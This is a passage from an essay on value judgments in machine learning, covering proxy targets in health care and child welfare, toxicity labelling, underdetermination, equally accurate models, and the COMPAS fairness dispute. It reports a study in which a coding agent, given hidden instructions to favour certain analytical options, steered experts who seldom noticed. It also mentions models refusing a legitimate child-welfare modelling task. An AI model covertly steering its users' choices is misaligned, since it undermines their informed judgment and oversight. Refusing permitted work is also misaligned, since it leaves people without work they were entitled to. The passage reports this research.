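Obermeyer and colleagues trace the difference to unequal access to care, which leads health systems to spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reports an average gap of $1,801 a year. Suppose that full treatment for one chronic illness costs $5,000 a year. A woman who gets all the care she needs for four illnesses costs $20,000, and so does a man who gets only 80 per cent of the care he needs for five. A perfect predictor of cost would give them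 the same score, although he has more illnesses. Collecting more data on costs wouldn't help, because the predictions already contain no error.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. When they changed the model's target to include the number of chronic illnesses as well as cost, the bias fell by 84 per cent, according to the health-care research foundation NIHCM.

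The number of chronic illnesses is also a proxy for need. A doctor has to diagnose an illness before it enters the records, and patients who see doctors less often get fewer diagnoses. The new target may therefore have left some disparity that doesn't appear in the records, but illness is still a much closer proxy for need than spending is.

Whether cost is the wrong target depends on the aim. An insurer setting next year's budget needs to know what patients will cost, and the original scores would suit that purpose. The health systems wanted to find patients with complex needs, so cost was the wrong target by their own standard. If a company openly aimed to enrol the patients who would cost it the most, critics would have to argue that the aim was unfair, because cost would be the right thing to measure for that aim.

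### Targets that include a value judgment

Some prediction targets, such as the amount of a hospital bill, don't depend on anyone's values, but others can't be defined without saying what is good or bad. Jigsaw, a Google unit that built software for moderating online comments, defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Deciding whether a comment is unreasonable is at least partly a value judgment. A developer could avoid that judgment by predicting only whether people leave, but then a polite correction that embarrassed a bigot into leaving would count as toxic, and an insult that regular users had learned to put up with would not.

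In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova uses the term "mixed claim" for an empirical claim about causes or correlations in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgment. "Having a child increases well-being" is a mixed claim. Suppose new parents feel less pleasure from hour to hour but are more satisfied with their lives. The claim is then false if well-being means pleasure and true if it means satisfaction. A survey can measure both, but it can't settle which makes a life go well. An employer who wants to predict merit has a similar problem, since the person who sells the most may not be the one who helps colleagues the most.

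Ernest Nagel, a mid-century philosopher of science, offered a way to keep such judgments out of science. He distinguished judging that something meets a standard from approving of the standard. A doctor can use a blood test to find that a patient is anaemic without judging whether anaemia is good or bad. A developer could predict whether a comment meets Jigsaw's definition without endorsing the definition. The distinction works when the standard is as precise as a blood count, but applying a term like "unreasonable" requires a value judgment.

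Alexandrova accepts mixed claims but wants researchers to state the value judgments behind their definitions, check whether people dispute them, and discuss the disputed ones with the people the research affects. This would stop researchers from imposing their own view of well-being unnoticed, but the resulting measure would still contain a view of well-being.

Developers often define toxicity by paying annotators to label examples. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022) that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Averaging the labels doesn't remove the influence of such attitudes. Suppose 80 per cent of one group would call a post toxic, but only 40 per cent of another group would. If a developer recruits equal numbers from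 both, a model trained with squared error should give the post 0.6. If three quarters of the annotators come from the first group, it should give 0.7, and if only a quarter do, 0.5. Each number can be a perfectly calibrated prediction of how that panel would vote, but the developer still has to decide whose votes to count.

Disagreement alone doesn't show that a target is evaluative. The experts in Douglas's dioxin example disagreed about which rats had liver cancer, but each rat either had it or didn't, and better evidence might have settled the question. By contrast, two annotators can agree about what a post says, who wrote it and how readers reacted, and still have a disagreement about whether it was acceptable that more evidence of the same kind won't resolve.

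### Outcomes that past decisions have changed

A factual and relevant target can still mislead if earlier decisions affected the recorded outcomes. When somebody calls a child-welfare hotline about a child, a worker decides whether to screen the child in, for an investigation and possible services, or screen the child out. The worker needs to know how much danger the child would face if nobody intervened. Agencies can't observe that danger directly, so *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) uses a new referral within six months as a proxy.

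Let *X* be the recorded facts about a child. Let *T* be 1 if a worker screened the child in and 0 if not, and let *Y* be 1 if someone referred the child again and 0 if not. *Y*(0) is the value *Y* would take if the worker screened the child out, and *Y*(1) is the value if the worker screened the child in. The worker needs E[*Y*(0) | *X*], the expected outcome without intervention for children with the same recorded facts. A model trained on all past cases instead estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the average outcome under the decisions workers actually made.

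The two can rank children in opposite orders, as in this invented example.

| | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|
| Share whom workers screened in | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of another referral if screened out | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Risk of another referral if screened in | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Recorded average | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The recorded average for the younger children is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.18, which is low because workers have usually helped them. A model that learned these averages would be perfectly calibrated on past records, but it would rank the older children first, even though the younger ones face the greater risk if workers screen them out.

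Let *s* be the share of children with given recorded facts whom workers screened in. If nothing beyond *X* connects the workers' decisions with the children's risk, then

E[*Y*(0) | *X*] − E[*Y* | *X*] = *s* × (E[*Y*(0) | *X*] − E[*Y*(1) | *X*]).

The model's error is therefore largest where workers intervened often and the intervention did the most good.

Developers can avoid the error by training only on children whom workers screened out, which gives estimated risks of 0.50 and 0.30 in the example. Or they can weight each screened-out child by 1 divided by the probability that workers would screen out such a child. Workers screened out 20 of 100 younger children, and 10 of those 20 were referred again. Each of the 20 gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so the 10 count as 50 out of 100, and the estimated risk is again 0.50.

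Both methods depend on assumptions that Zhang and Coston set out. One, consistency, is that the recorded outcome is the one that would follow from the decision the worker made. Another is that a decision about one child doesn't affect another child's outcome, which could fail for siblings. A third, overlap, is that workers screened out at least some children of every kind for whom the agency wants predictions. If they always screened in infants with broken bones, the records contain no evidence of what happens to such infants when nobody intervenes.

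Conditional ignorability is the hardest assumption to defend. It requires that, among children with the same recorded facts, the workers' decisions were unrelated to what would have happened without intervention. A worker who hears fear in a caller's voice may screen a child in for a reason that never enters the database. Suppose workers had used such clues to identify the younger children in most danger, so that the 20 they screened out had a risk of only 0.20. A model trained on those 20 would estimate the risk for all younger children as 0.20 instead of 0.50. Nobody could detect this from the records alone, because they don't show what would have happened to the other 80 if they had been screened out.

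Estimating the outcome without intervention also doesn't determine whom to help. Zhang and Coston note that an agency running a job-training scheme can give priority to the people with the worst prospects without help or to those who would benefit most. If services would reduce one child's risk from 0.60 to 0.55 and another's from 0.50 to 0.10, the first child is in more danger without them, but the second has more to gain. Choosing between these targets requires a moral view about how to weigh need against benefit.

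### Whether language models choose the right target

Analysts increasingly ask language models to write code for predictive models, and often let the language models choose what to predict. Zhang and Coston tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on this task, using two data sets about child welfare, one about health care and one about employment. Each prompt described the problem, explained the columns of data, showed ten example rows and asked for Python code. They wrote seven versions of the prompt with different amounts of guidance and sent each version to each model 30 times per data set, which produced 9,240 responses.

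The table shows the share of responses whose code estimated what the outcome would be without the intervention. The plain description covered how the intervention affects outcomes and when people would use the predictions, but left the target implicit. The full specification stated the target, the ignorability assumption and the procedure.

| Models and prompt | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
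|---|---|---|---|
| Six earlier models, no guidance | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Six earlier models, plain description | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Six earlier models, full specification | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Five newer models, no guidance | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Five newer models, plain description | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Five newer models, full specification | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models could nearly always find the right target once the prompt explained what the predictions were for. Without that explanation, many responses mentioned the problem but left it in the code. This happened in 86 of the newer models' child-welfare responses (57 per cent), 63 of which included a warning that the code didn't estimate outcomes without intervention. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did better on employment because the data came from a well-known study that causation researchers have analysed many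 times.

Not every unguided response chose the wrong target. An agency planning next year's staffing may want to know how many children will be referred again if workers keep making decisions as before, and E[*Y* | *X*] is then the right target. But when the code runs and predicts the wrong quantity for the user's purpose, the user may not realise that there was a choice to make.

When the prompt told the models to train only on untreated cases, nearly all the code did so. But among responses with suitable code, only 2.4 per cent from the earlier models and 21.1 per cent from the newer ones named any assumption that the method requires. One such assumption is ignorability, which means that no unrecorded factor influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome. An analyst who doesn't know about it would have no reason to ask hotline workers what they had noticed but not recorded.

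Zhang and Coston scored the responses with one of the six earlier language models they were testing. Its judgments of the newer models' code matched an author's in 104 of 105 cases. Zhang and Coston didn't run the code or observe analysts using it, and their child-welfare and health-care records were synthetic. Some models raised ethical objections to the work itself. The earlier models refused to build the child-welfare model in 44 responses, 43 of them from one OpenAI model.

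### Experts who follow their AI agents

One might expect a human expert to correct a poor choice of target. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) studied how much experts defer to AI agents when more than one choice is reasonable. They gave 50 causal inference practitioners an hour-long task for a fictional farming cooperative. Working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the participants had to estimate how an advisory programme affected farms' productivity and recommend whether to expand or end it.

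*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four analytical choices in the task, each with two defensible options. Participants could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, compare farms using one of two statistical methods, study all the cooperative's farms or only the enrolled ones, and weight farms equally or by production. Such choices can reflect different interests, since a farmer short of land cares about yield per hectare and one short of money about yield per dollar. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for that option and to change its mind if the data clearly went against it (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026).

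Participants chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The figure was 92 per cent on the outcome measure. When justifying their choices afterwards, 77 per cent of participants repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

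The evidence on the final recommendation is less clear. The agent's assigned preference for expanding or ending the programme shifted recommendations by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the preferences assigned for the four earlier choices alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one.

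The participants had some reason to trust the agent. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The agent improved the parts of the work that had right answers, but it also determined choices for which there was no right answer.

The agents were told to take sides, so the experiment may exaggerate what happens in ordinary use. But agents without such instructions aren't neutral either. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned preferences made the same five choices in 91 per cent of runs. If many teams used that agent, their agreement could look like independent support for one answer. The study also used a single task in a field new to the participants, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people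 had begun.

Expertise may offer more protection against mistakes than against one-sided advice, because experts can find errors by checking, but choosing one defensible measure over another is not an error. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals took the same data science assessment with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often accepted finishing less so that they could check the agent's work. In the farming study, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence.

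### Whether choosing a target comes before the science

A defender of the value-free ideal can accept all of this, because choosing a target is a way of choosing a question, and the ideal has always allowed values to guide that choice. On this view, the health systems' predictions were accurate, and their mistake was in what they chose to predict.

Once people have fixed a precise factual target, their values don't determine whether the predictions match it. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients had more illnesses than white patients with the same score, which was true whatever anyone thought about fairness. If that comparison had depended on the researchers' politics, the algorithm's makers could have dismissed it as an opinion.

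But the reply works only when the question is stated in enough detail. The four choices in the farming study allow 16 different analyses of whether the advisory programme raises productivity. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave AI agents different personas and found that they often reached opposing conclusions from the same data and question, in line with their personas' beliefs. On an immigration data set that 42 human teams had analysed, the agents reproduced 72 per cent of the gap between ideological camps. A defender could say that each analysis answers its own, more precise question. That is consistent, but it means that analysts keep choosing questions throughout their work, so the people who commissioned it can't supply all the values at the start.

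The reply also doesn't cover the claims that connect a target to its purpose, for example that cost tracks need closely enough or that hotline workers relied only on recorded facts. These are factual hypotheses that someone accepts on incomplete evidence, so Rudner's argument applies to them directly. An agency could hedge by calculating risks under several assumptions about what workers had noticed, but it would still have to decide which assumptions were too far-fetched to include.

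Developers make value judgments when they define toxicity, and annotators make more whenever they apply the definition. A developer can make the target factual by predicting how a particular panel would vote. A website that deletes comments based on those predictions then needs a reason to give that panel authority over its users.

For a deployed system, the reply supports a narrower claim than the one users rely on. Hospitals wanted to know which patients to help, and accurate cost predictions don't establish that. The vendor could honestly label the score "predicted cost" and leave the hospital to decide whether cost is a good enough guide to need. To decide that, the hospital would have to find out which patients had low costs because they were healthy and which had low costs because they couldn't get care.

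## Choosing among models that fit the data equally well

After people choose a target, a learning method still has to generalize from recorded cases to new ones. Suppose a bank records three yes-or-no facts about each borrower: whether she has a job, has savings and has missed a payment before. These facts define eight kinds of borrower. The bank has records for six of them, and within each kind either everyone repaid or everyone defaulted. Four rules fit these records perfectly, because a rule can predict either repayment or default for each of the two remaining kinds. Philosophers use the term underdetermination for cases like this, where the data fit several hypotheses that disagree about new cases.

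To choose among the four rules, the bank needs an inductive assumption, which goes beyond the data and lets a learning method generalise. For example, it might assume that having savings never makes a borrower less likely to repay.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Any method's predictions for the two missing kinds of borrower are both right under one of the four rules, half right under two, and both wrong under the last. On average, the method gets half of the new cases right. The same is true of a method that always predicts the opposite of the pattern in the records. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 generalises this result. If every way the unseen cases could turn out gets equal weight, every learning method does as well on average as guessing.

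The theorem does not imply that all methods are equally good in the actual world. It averages over every possibility with equal weight, which amounts to assuming that the past is no guide to the future. Sterkenburg calls this question-begging. Another version of the theorem, which doesn't use an average, shows that for any learning method there is some possible situation in which it will probably do badly. Anyone who uses a method is therefore assuming that they are not in such a situation.

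This conflicts with a popular idea about machine learning, that scientists don't need theories if they have enough data. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, calls this idea the "theory-free ideal" and argues that it leads researchers to mistake arbitrary modelling choices for discoveries. Andrews's example of success is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, whose designers relied on a good deal of biology. They gave it related sequences as well as the protein's own amino acid sequence, because amino acids that are far apart in the sequence but tend to vary together may touch in the folded protein.

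Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, disagree in part. They hold that building a model is mostly independent of the theories of the science that uses it, and that the model depends on theory only in a weak sense. But a method that uses no biology still needs some assumption to generalise. Showing that a method needs theory also doesn't show that it needs moral values, and Andrews takes no position on the value-free ideal.

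### From assumptions to moral and political values

In *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning* (2020), Dotan uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that values are essential to choosing theories. She wanted an argument that critics couldn't dismiss as applying only to politically loaded subjects or only to fallible human scientists. It has three steps:

1. Without assumptions about the problem, predictive accuracy gives no reason to prefer one hypothesis to another.
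2. Scientists could turn to another epistemic virtue, such as simplicity, but they would have to justify it without saying that it leads to accurate theories.
3. Non-epistemic values are the natural candidates to fill the gap.

Johnson reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the theorem. Everyone who generalises from limited data needs what she calls canons of inference. A defender of the value-free ideal would let engineers use epistemic canons, such as those the historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed in 1977, but not moral or political ones. Johnson replies with an argument from the philosopher Helen Longino, who denies that anyone can draw a clear line between the two kinds. Johnson finds two versions of this argument.

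Kuhn's list of criteria for choosing theories includes consistency with the theories scientists already accept. Longino's alternative list includes novelty instead. If the accepted theories have ignored women, preferring consistency to novelty protects those theories from challenge. Longino therefore thinks the justification for choosing one criterion over the other is political, even if applying either one is a technical matter. Similarly, an engineer who chooses a simple model over a flexible one may have to defend the choice by explaining what the model is for.

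The other version concerns the effect of applying a criterion such as simplicity in an unjust society. Johnson's example is the sleeping drug Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992. The clinical trials ignored average differences in metabolism between men and women, so both were recommended the same dose. Some twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice as much as they should. Many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson says the researchers had treated the male body as the standard for the sake of simplicity, which reinforced the priority that society already gave men.

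The first version shows that political reasons can support a criterion, but not that they must. An engineer with few records might choose a simple model because flexible models often mistake chance patterns for real ones. The Ambien case is harder to dismiss, because simplicity was a reason to use a single standard body but not to choose a man's. A theory based on women's bodies would have been just as simple, and men would have received too little of the drug. Social assumptions decided which body was used, apparently without anyone noticing. But the trials also got a fact wrong, and comparing how men and women process the drug would have revealed the error. Accuracy is on Kuhn's list too, so someone using only epistemic criteria had a good reason to object.

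A procedure can have such effects whatever its designers' motives. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, describes how Toronto-area schools assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order in the 2020/2021 school year. The schools were slow to hire enough teachers for the last classes, so pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. Ratti and Russo, in *Science and Values*, call this direction of influence "from science to values". Such effects are a good reason to check what a method will do where it is used, but they don't show that anyone needed a moral value to justify the method's predictions.

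### Assumptions that people adopt because they think them true

Sterkenburg's answer to Johnson and Dotan relies on a distinction from *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2022). A learning algorithm combines a general rule for learning with assumptions about a particular subject. One such rule is to take a fixed class of candidate models and pick the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. The class contains the assumptions, since the rule can never pick a model outside it.

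Mathematicians can justify this general rule without knowing the subject. Suppose the class contains *N* models, and the training data are *n* independent cases from the same source as the future ones. Then, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the chosen model's error rate on new cases exceeds that of the best model in the class by at most

√(2 ln(2*N*/*δ*) / *n*).

With 10,000 cases and *δ* = 0.05, this is about 4.6 percentage points for 1,000 models and 5.9 for a million. The guarantee holds for any source of cases. It is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem because it compares the chosen model only with others in the class, and every model in the class may be bad.

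This guarantee also answers Dotan's second step. A smaller class gives a stronger guarantee, so an engineer who wants accuracy has a reason to keep the class small. Sterkenburg grants that the theory involves some practical choices. Theorists assume that cases are independent partly because this simplifies the mathematics, and the assumption is false in some real problems.

The guarantee doesn't determine which models an engineer should put in the class. Sterkenburg argues that people can adopt an assumption about this because they believe it is true. For example, a chemist who finds that a few samples of a salt have a certain crystal form may conclude that all samples do, relying on the principle that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form. Her evidence doesn't prove the principle, but she uses it because she believes it is true of crystals, not to serve a moral or political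 aim.

A sceptic can ask what justifies the principle, and then what justifies the answer. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that such questions never reach a foundation, because any defence of learning from experience already relies on experience. Sterkenburg replies that if Hume was right, moral values can't supply the foundation either, or they would have solved his problem. The lack of an epistemic justification therefore doesn't by itself give moral values a role. Johnson suggests that people have to stop justifying somewhere, and that where to stop is a practical decision. Sterkenburg answers that this assumes a theory of justification that requires designers to make such a decision.

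Sterkenburg has the stronger argument when the question is what to believe. The bank may want people with savings to get loans, but wanting this does not make them more likely to repay. If it chose among the four rules on that basis and then believed the resulting predictions, it would be giving values the direct role that Douglas forbids. It could still make a moral or commercial decision to lend to the missing kinds of borrower while admitting that it doesn't know whether they will repay.

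Ratti (2026), in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, argues that even the assumption that the world will not change drastically raises an ethical issue, because it helps to erode human agency. This objection seems strongest when an institution treats someone's past as settling what she will do next. But the objection is to treating people this way, so the assumption may still be true.

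### What building a real system adds

Sterkenburg does not conclude that machine learning is value-free. He returns to LeCun's digit-reading network, whose designers built in knowledge of shapes. They also kept the number of adjustable parameters low because theory suggested this would help the network read new digits correctly.

But knowledge of shapes and learning theory left many details open. The general rule is to find the model with the fewest mistakes, but no practical method could guarantee finding it. The team used a procedure that improves the network in small steps and finds only an approximate solution. They also had to choose the function each unit computes and the random numbers from which training starts. Nobody had shown that their choices were the most accurate ones available, and the team made them partly on the basis of convenience and computing time. Sterkenburg uses a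 borrowed phrase, "epistemically unforced", to describe such choices.

The training images came from American mail that passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office. The team noted that the network failed on some writing styles missing from those images. Someone had to judge that the sample was good enough, which depends on how much a misread postcode matters. Sterkenburg adds that social and ethical considerations from one stage of a real project can affect the others because the stages overlap.

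His concession is more modest than Johnson's conclusion. A choice that the evidence doesn't settle becomes morally important when the options treat people differently.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about people

Models trained on the same records are often about equally accurate but make different predictions for some people. Researchers call a set of such models a Rashomon set, after the 1950 film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. Two models that are each wrong about 10 per cent of people can disagree about as many as 20 per cent, if they are wrong about different people.

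*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. Staff consider its ratings when they advise on parole and prison conditions. Singh and Castillo assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, with 43 facts about each person. They counted someone as reoffending only if he committed a new crime within five years and went back to prison for it.

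They then looked for simple scoring models that add up points for these facts. They allowed no negative points, so that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's score. After finding the most accurate models they could, they searched for others whose training error was at most one percentage point higher and whose error rates differed as little as possible between age, sex and nationality groups. This gave them 78 models.

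The models weighted the 43 facts very differently, yet any two gave the same prediction, on average, for about 91 per cent of the 1,881 people released in 2019, whose records Singh and Castillo had kept for testing. By a formula that they prove, this average could be as low as 57 per cent for 78 models that are each wrong for about 30 per cent of people. But all 78 models gave the same prediction for only about 70 per cent of the test group. For the other 30 per cent, more than 500 people, the prediction depended on which model the prison used.

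Most of these people had scores near the threshold. Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score any of the models produces. They appeal to the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant, and point out that the prisoner is the one harmed when a model overestimates the risk. The table compares the results on the test group. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reoffenders a model identifies and the share of other people it correctly clears.

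| Method | Balanced accuracy | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed | Largest gap between groups in wrongful flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as now used | 55% | 5% | 84% | 7.5 points |
| CatBoost, a more complex method | 71% | 47% | 12% | 11.4 points |
| Most accurate simple models found | 70% | 43% | 17% | 2.5 points |
| Lowest score from the 78 models | 71% | 28% | 31% | 0.5 points |

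*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) also reports that medical models with statistically indistinguishable performance gave some patients conflicting predictions. More powerful models disagreed less because they were more accurate, and combining several models helped when the combination could decline to answer. The Catalan figure of 91 per cent may be unusually high, since Singh and Castillo note that earlier work often found more disagreement. They suggest that their extra requirements on fairness and rehabilitation narrowed the range of models.

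### What it costs to choose on moral grounds

Choosing among such models on moral grounds reduces accuracy only slightly because engineers have already excluded the inaccurate ones. In Catalonia, picking any of the 78 models could add at most one percentage point to the error on the training data. Many models are nearly tied because reoffending is hard to predict. Different scoring rules capture the same weak patterns and differ mainly in how they score people whose records contain little useful information.

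Whether two models are equally accurate still depends on the measure. The last two rows of the table have almost the same balanced accuracy, but their errors affect different people. About 29 per cent of the test group reoffended, so the lowest-score policy would wrongly flag about 200 fewer people and miss about 77 more reoffenders than the most accurate simple models. Someone who thinks a miss is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a wrongful flag should reject the policy. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that the additional misses would harm public safety, though their policy misses far fewer reoffenders than RisCanvi does now.

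The policy may also have succeeded for a reason unrelated to legal principle. For people released between 2015 and 2018, the training data included those who had reoffended but left out everyone else, because five years had not yet passed. As a result, about 55 per cent of the training cases were reoffenders, compared with 29 per cent of the test group. Singh and Castillo think this partly explains why lower scores worked well. If so, choosing lower scores partly corrected a flaw in the training data. Engineers should look for such flaws before they treat a disagreement between models as purely moral, because models that perform equally well on average may not do so for a particular kind of person.

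The existence of equally accurate models gives some support to the view that accuracy and ethics can be separated. Engineers can first search for accurate models, and somebody else can then choose among them on moral grounds, without treating a moral preference as evidence about who will reoffend. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends a procedure of this kind for systems that European law classes as high-risk. Providers would look for models of comparable accuracy and tell the organisations using their systems where the models' predictions conflict.

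But the same facts count against a stronger form of separation, in which engineers deliver the single most accurate model and ethics begins afterwards. Equally accurate models disagree about the disputed prisoners, so an engineer who installs the first good model the software finds still determines how the prison will classify them. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes the resulting "crisis of justifiability": someone refused a loan under one model can point to an equally accurate model that would have approved it, and the lender can't reply that its own model was more accurate. Engineers also have to decide how small a difference in accuracy counts as a tie, and that decision depends partly on the harm extra errors would cause.

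The division of labour therefore works better if engineers report how the models disagree as well as a score. Prison staff could learn that 40 of the 78 models rate a man as likely to reoffend and 38 do not, and then decide whether to give him the benefit of the doubt. Under the lowest-score policy, they would see only a low score, because that decision would already be built into the software.

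## Accurate predictions drawn from group statistics

Singh and Castillo greatly narrowed the gap in wrongful flags between groups of Catalan prisoners by choosing carefully among equally accurate models. But no imperfect model can treat two groups equally by every reasonable standard when one reoffends more often than the other. Researchers proved this after a dispute over COMPAS, the software that many American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Their proof concerns how errors are distributed between groups, but some philosophers argue that a prediction based on group statistics can also wrong an individual, even when the evidence supports it.

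### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, based on criminal records and answers to a questionnaire that doesn't ask about race. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica accused the software of bias against Black defendants. ProPublica had obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. As its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, the reporters matched scores from 2013 and 2014 with later criminal records, and counted people as reoffending if the police arrested them for a new offence within two years. They treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and found the following for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

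| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share arrested again (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged, among those not arrested again (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share not flagged, among those arrested again (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share arrested again, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high score. Differences in age and criminal record explain part of this gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) calculated that the odds of a high score in this group were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

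Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, based its defence on the last row of the table. A high score was followed by a new arrest about equally often in both groups, so it was equally predictive. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also rejected the accusation and showed that the scores were well calibrated for both races. ProPublica had reported that the overall error rates were similar. The two sides therefore agreed on much of the arithmetic but disagreed about which figures would show bias.

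Some of ProPublica's figures were wrong, however. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had wrongly kept in its data some reoffenders whom COMPAS had scored too late for a full two-year follow-up. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. It also changes the share of flagged people who reoffended, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates central to the accusation.

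### Why the two demands conflict

Let *b* be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate, FNR its false negative rate, and PPV its positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people for whom the outcome is true. Northpointe's standard, called predictive parity, requires the PPV to be the same in each group. ProPublica's standard requires equal FPRs and equal FNRs across groups.

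In a group of *N* people, *bN* will reoffend, and the tool flags *bN*(1 − FNR) of them. These make up a share PPV of everyone it flags, so for each of them it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people who won't reoffend. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − *b*)*N* people who won't reoffend gives Chouldechova's formula:

FPR = [*b*/(1 − *b*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no false positives or finds no reoffenders. Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.3 in two groups of 600 people.

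| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Of these, flagged | 210 | 126 |
| People who won't reoffend | 300 | 420 |
| Of these, flagged | 140 | 84 |
| PPV | 210/350 = 60% | 126/210 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 140/300 = 47% | 84/420 = 20% |

An engineer could reduce the first group's false positive rate to 20 per cent and keep its PPV at 60 per cent, but only if the tool missed 70 per cent of that group's reoffenders instead of 30 per cent. Chouldechova found almost the same tradeoff in the Broward County data, where matching the white false positive rate at an equal PPV would have meant missing about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders. The engineer could instead give both groups a false positive rate of 20 per cent and a false negative rate of 30 per cent. A flag would then be right 78 per cent of the time in the first group and 60 per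 cent in the second, and a judge who knew this would have reason to take a flag more seriously in the first group.

The formula requires some imbalance in error rates but doesn't determine how large it is or which error rate must differ. If a tool had flagged the same share of white reoffenders as COMPAS did of Black reoffenders, and 59 per cent of the white defendants it flagged had still reoffended, the white false positive rate would have been about 32 per cent instead of 23. The gap in false positives would have been smaller, and the gap in false negatives would have disappeared. Different base rates therefore don't excuse every disparity a tool produces.

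Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result about scores, without using a threshold. They require calibration in each group. They also require reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and people who don't reoffend to have the same average score in both groups. Call these two averages *x* and *y*. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so

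*b* = *bx* + (1 − *b*)*y*, which rearranges to *b*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *b*)*y*.

This can hold for two different values of *b* only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means the tool predicts perfectly. Otherwise the groups must have equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that nearly meeting all three requirements takes nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Their theorem applies to any way of assigning risks, so replacing the software with human judges would not avoid it.

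### Which standard matters morally

The theorem shows that the standards conflict, but the conflict is a moral problem only if fairness requires both. Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that fairness does not require equal false positive rates. His example is a caving trip that is dangerous for anyone over six feet tall. The organisers don't know people's heights, so they exclude everyone with a long stride. Suppose a given stride is equally good evidence of height in both sexes. Men are taller on average, so the organisers will exclude a larger share of the men who would have been safe than of the women who would have been safe, perhaps 40 of 80 men compared with 20 of 100 women. To equalise these rates, they would have to exclude some women while admitting men who were equally likely to be too tall.

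Equalising COMPAS's false positive rates would likewise mean detaining some white defendants while releasing Black defendants with the same estimated risk. Long thinks a fair procedure instead sets its decision thresholds to give proper weight to the interests of everyone it might misjudge. He adds a case in which officials give money to people at high risk of arrest. A false positive then benefits the person, and equalising the rates would make it harder for Black defendants to get the money.

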